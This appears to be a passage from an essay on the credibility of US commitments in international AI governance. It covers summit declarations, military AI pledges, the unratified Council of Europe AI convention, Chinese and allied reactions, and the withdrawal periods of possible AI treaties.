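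At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The Seoul summit six months later led to a network of government testing institutes, which the American institute helped found. Late in 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the American institute had done, but its members kept working on how to test models.

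At the Paris summit, three weeks after Trump's inauguration, Vice-President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI. The United States refused to sign the final statement, which China signed. Britain also refused, so the change of president, though a natural explanation for the American refusal, may not be the only one. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

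A year later Trump's government endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, along with China, Britain and more than 80 others. The text was voluntary and emphasised the spread of AI's benefits more than its dangers. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. That month the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the membership of a new UN scientific panel on AI. In 2024, by contrast, Washington and Beijing had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI, which the Lima readouts mention as an achievement.

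The American-led declaration on military AI shows how easily a government can let a pledge fade. When the State Department launched it in February 2023, the text included a line on human control over nuclear decisions. The version that other countries endorsed that November left the line out, so the Biden administration had dropped the document's most specific promise before any change of president. Nearly 60 countries, though not China, had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024.

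A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China supported a call for action. In 2024 the United States endorsed the next document, but China did not. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a set of principles, but neither the United States nor China did.

China's record makes it harder to blame American elections for inconsistent support for these declarations. Under the same leader, China signed at Bletchley, declined to sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, and signed at Paris and New Delhi. These were different texts, so neither China's refusal nor Trump's refusals broke an earlier promise. Trump has not formally withdrawn from any declaration that Biden signed, and he has little reason to, because ignoring a declaration carries no penalty and attracts less attention than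 withdrawing from it.

### A signature on a binding treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, drafted the first binding international treaty on AI. It obliges governments to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States took part in the negotiations and signed on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature. The treaty exempts national security and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. Critics attributed some of that flexibility to American demands.

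Biden did not send the treaty to the Senate in his last four months, and Trump has shown no interest in doing so. Under customary international law, a country that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Trump released the United States from an arms trade treaty in this way in 2019, but he has not done so with the AI convention. In January 2026 he ordered the country out of 66 international bodies, including a Council of Europe commission on constitutional law, but the list did not mention the convention.

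The United States therefore remains a signatory in name only. Other countries that made concessions to get its signature now have a weaker treaty without American participation. If negotiators had expected Trump to win, they would have done better to consider how likely the United States was to ratify before softening the text.

### How foreign governments judge American promises

According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, Xi told Biden in Lima that a man "cannot establish himself without credibility" and that trust would suffer if "the U.S. side" always said one thing and did another. He was talking about the country rather than one president. In the same readout, he also offered to work with Biden "and his successor".

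By November 2026 both governments were relying much more on the leaders themselves. Trump, who had about two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would avoid trouble "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the newspaper that "Trump is Xi's best option", because divisions inside the administration were behind the latest limits on chips. On her account, Trump's own officials were the threat to an agreement in 2026.

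Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that Republican losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that military contacts and crisis procedures could make the relationship "more durable and institutionalized". The US and Chinese governments had agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which officials could keep using after both leaders left office.

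These remarks are a weak guide to what Chinese planners expect after January 2029. Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper and had an interest in presenting the summit as a success. The planners could also doubt that the United States would slow its AI work even under Trump, who said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Kyle Chan, of Brookings, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

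American allies have more reason to worry about access to AI than about a broken pledge to test it. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and the largest computing companies. In November 2025 France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

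These governments are planning data centres and AI programmes that take years to produce benefits, which suggests they regard American unreliability as a lasting risk, as Iran did after the nuclear deal. If they held only Trump responsible, they could wait for the next president, as the theory of leader-specific punishment predicts. However, they also want the jobs and would probably build some of these projects anyway.

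### How quickly a successor could leave an AI treaty

A declaration needs no exit clause, but a treaty usually has one. A party to the Council of Europe convention can leave by giving three months' notice, counted to the start of the following month. Finke's proposal would require four months. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks for twelve. Suppose the United States had joined all three, and a new president gave notice on 20 January 2029:

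| Treaty | Date of exit | Share of the four-year term outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 1 May 2029 | 93% |
| Finke's proposal | 20 May 2029 | 92% |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | 20 January 2030 | 75% |

Even with a year's notice, a hostile president would be free of the treaty for most of the term. But the superintelligence draft would also require the departing country to help inspectors confirm, during the notice period, that it could not develop dangerous AI after leaving. A president who opposed the treaty because it held back American AI would gain very little by leaving on those terms. The clause would deter a successor who merely disliked the treaty's restrictions, but one determined to build the banned systems would have more reason to break the treaty outright than to give notice. Protection would then depend on how quickly other countries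 could detect the breach and what they were prepared to do about it.
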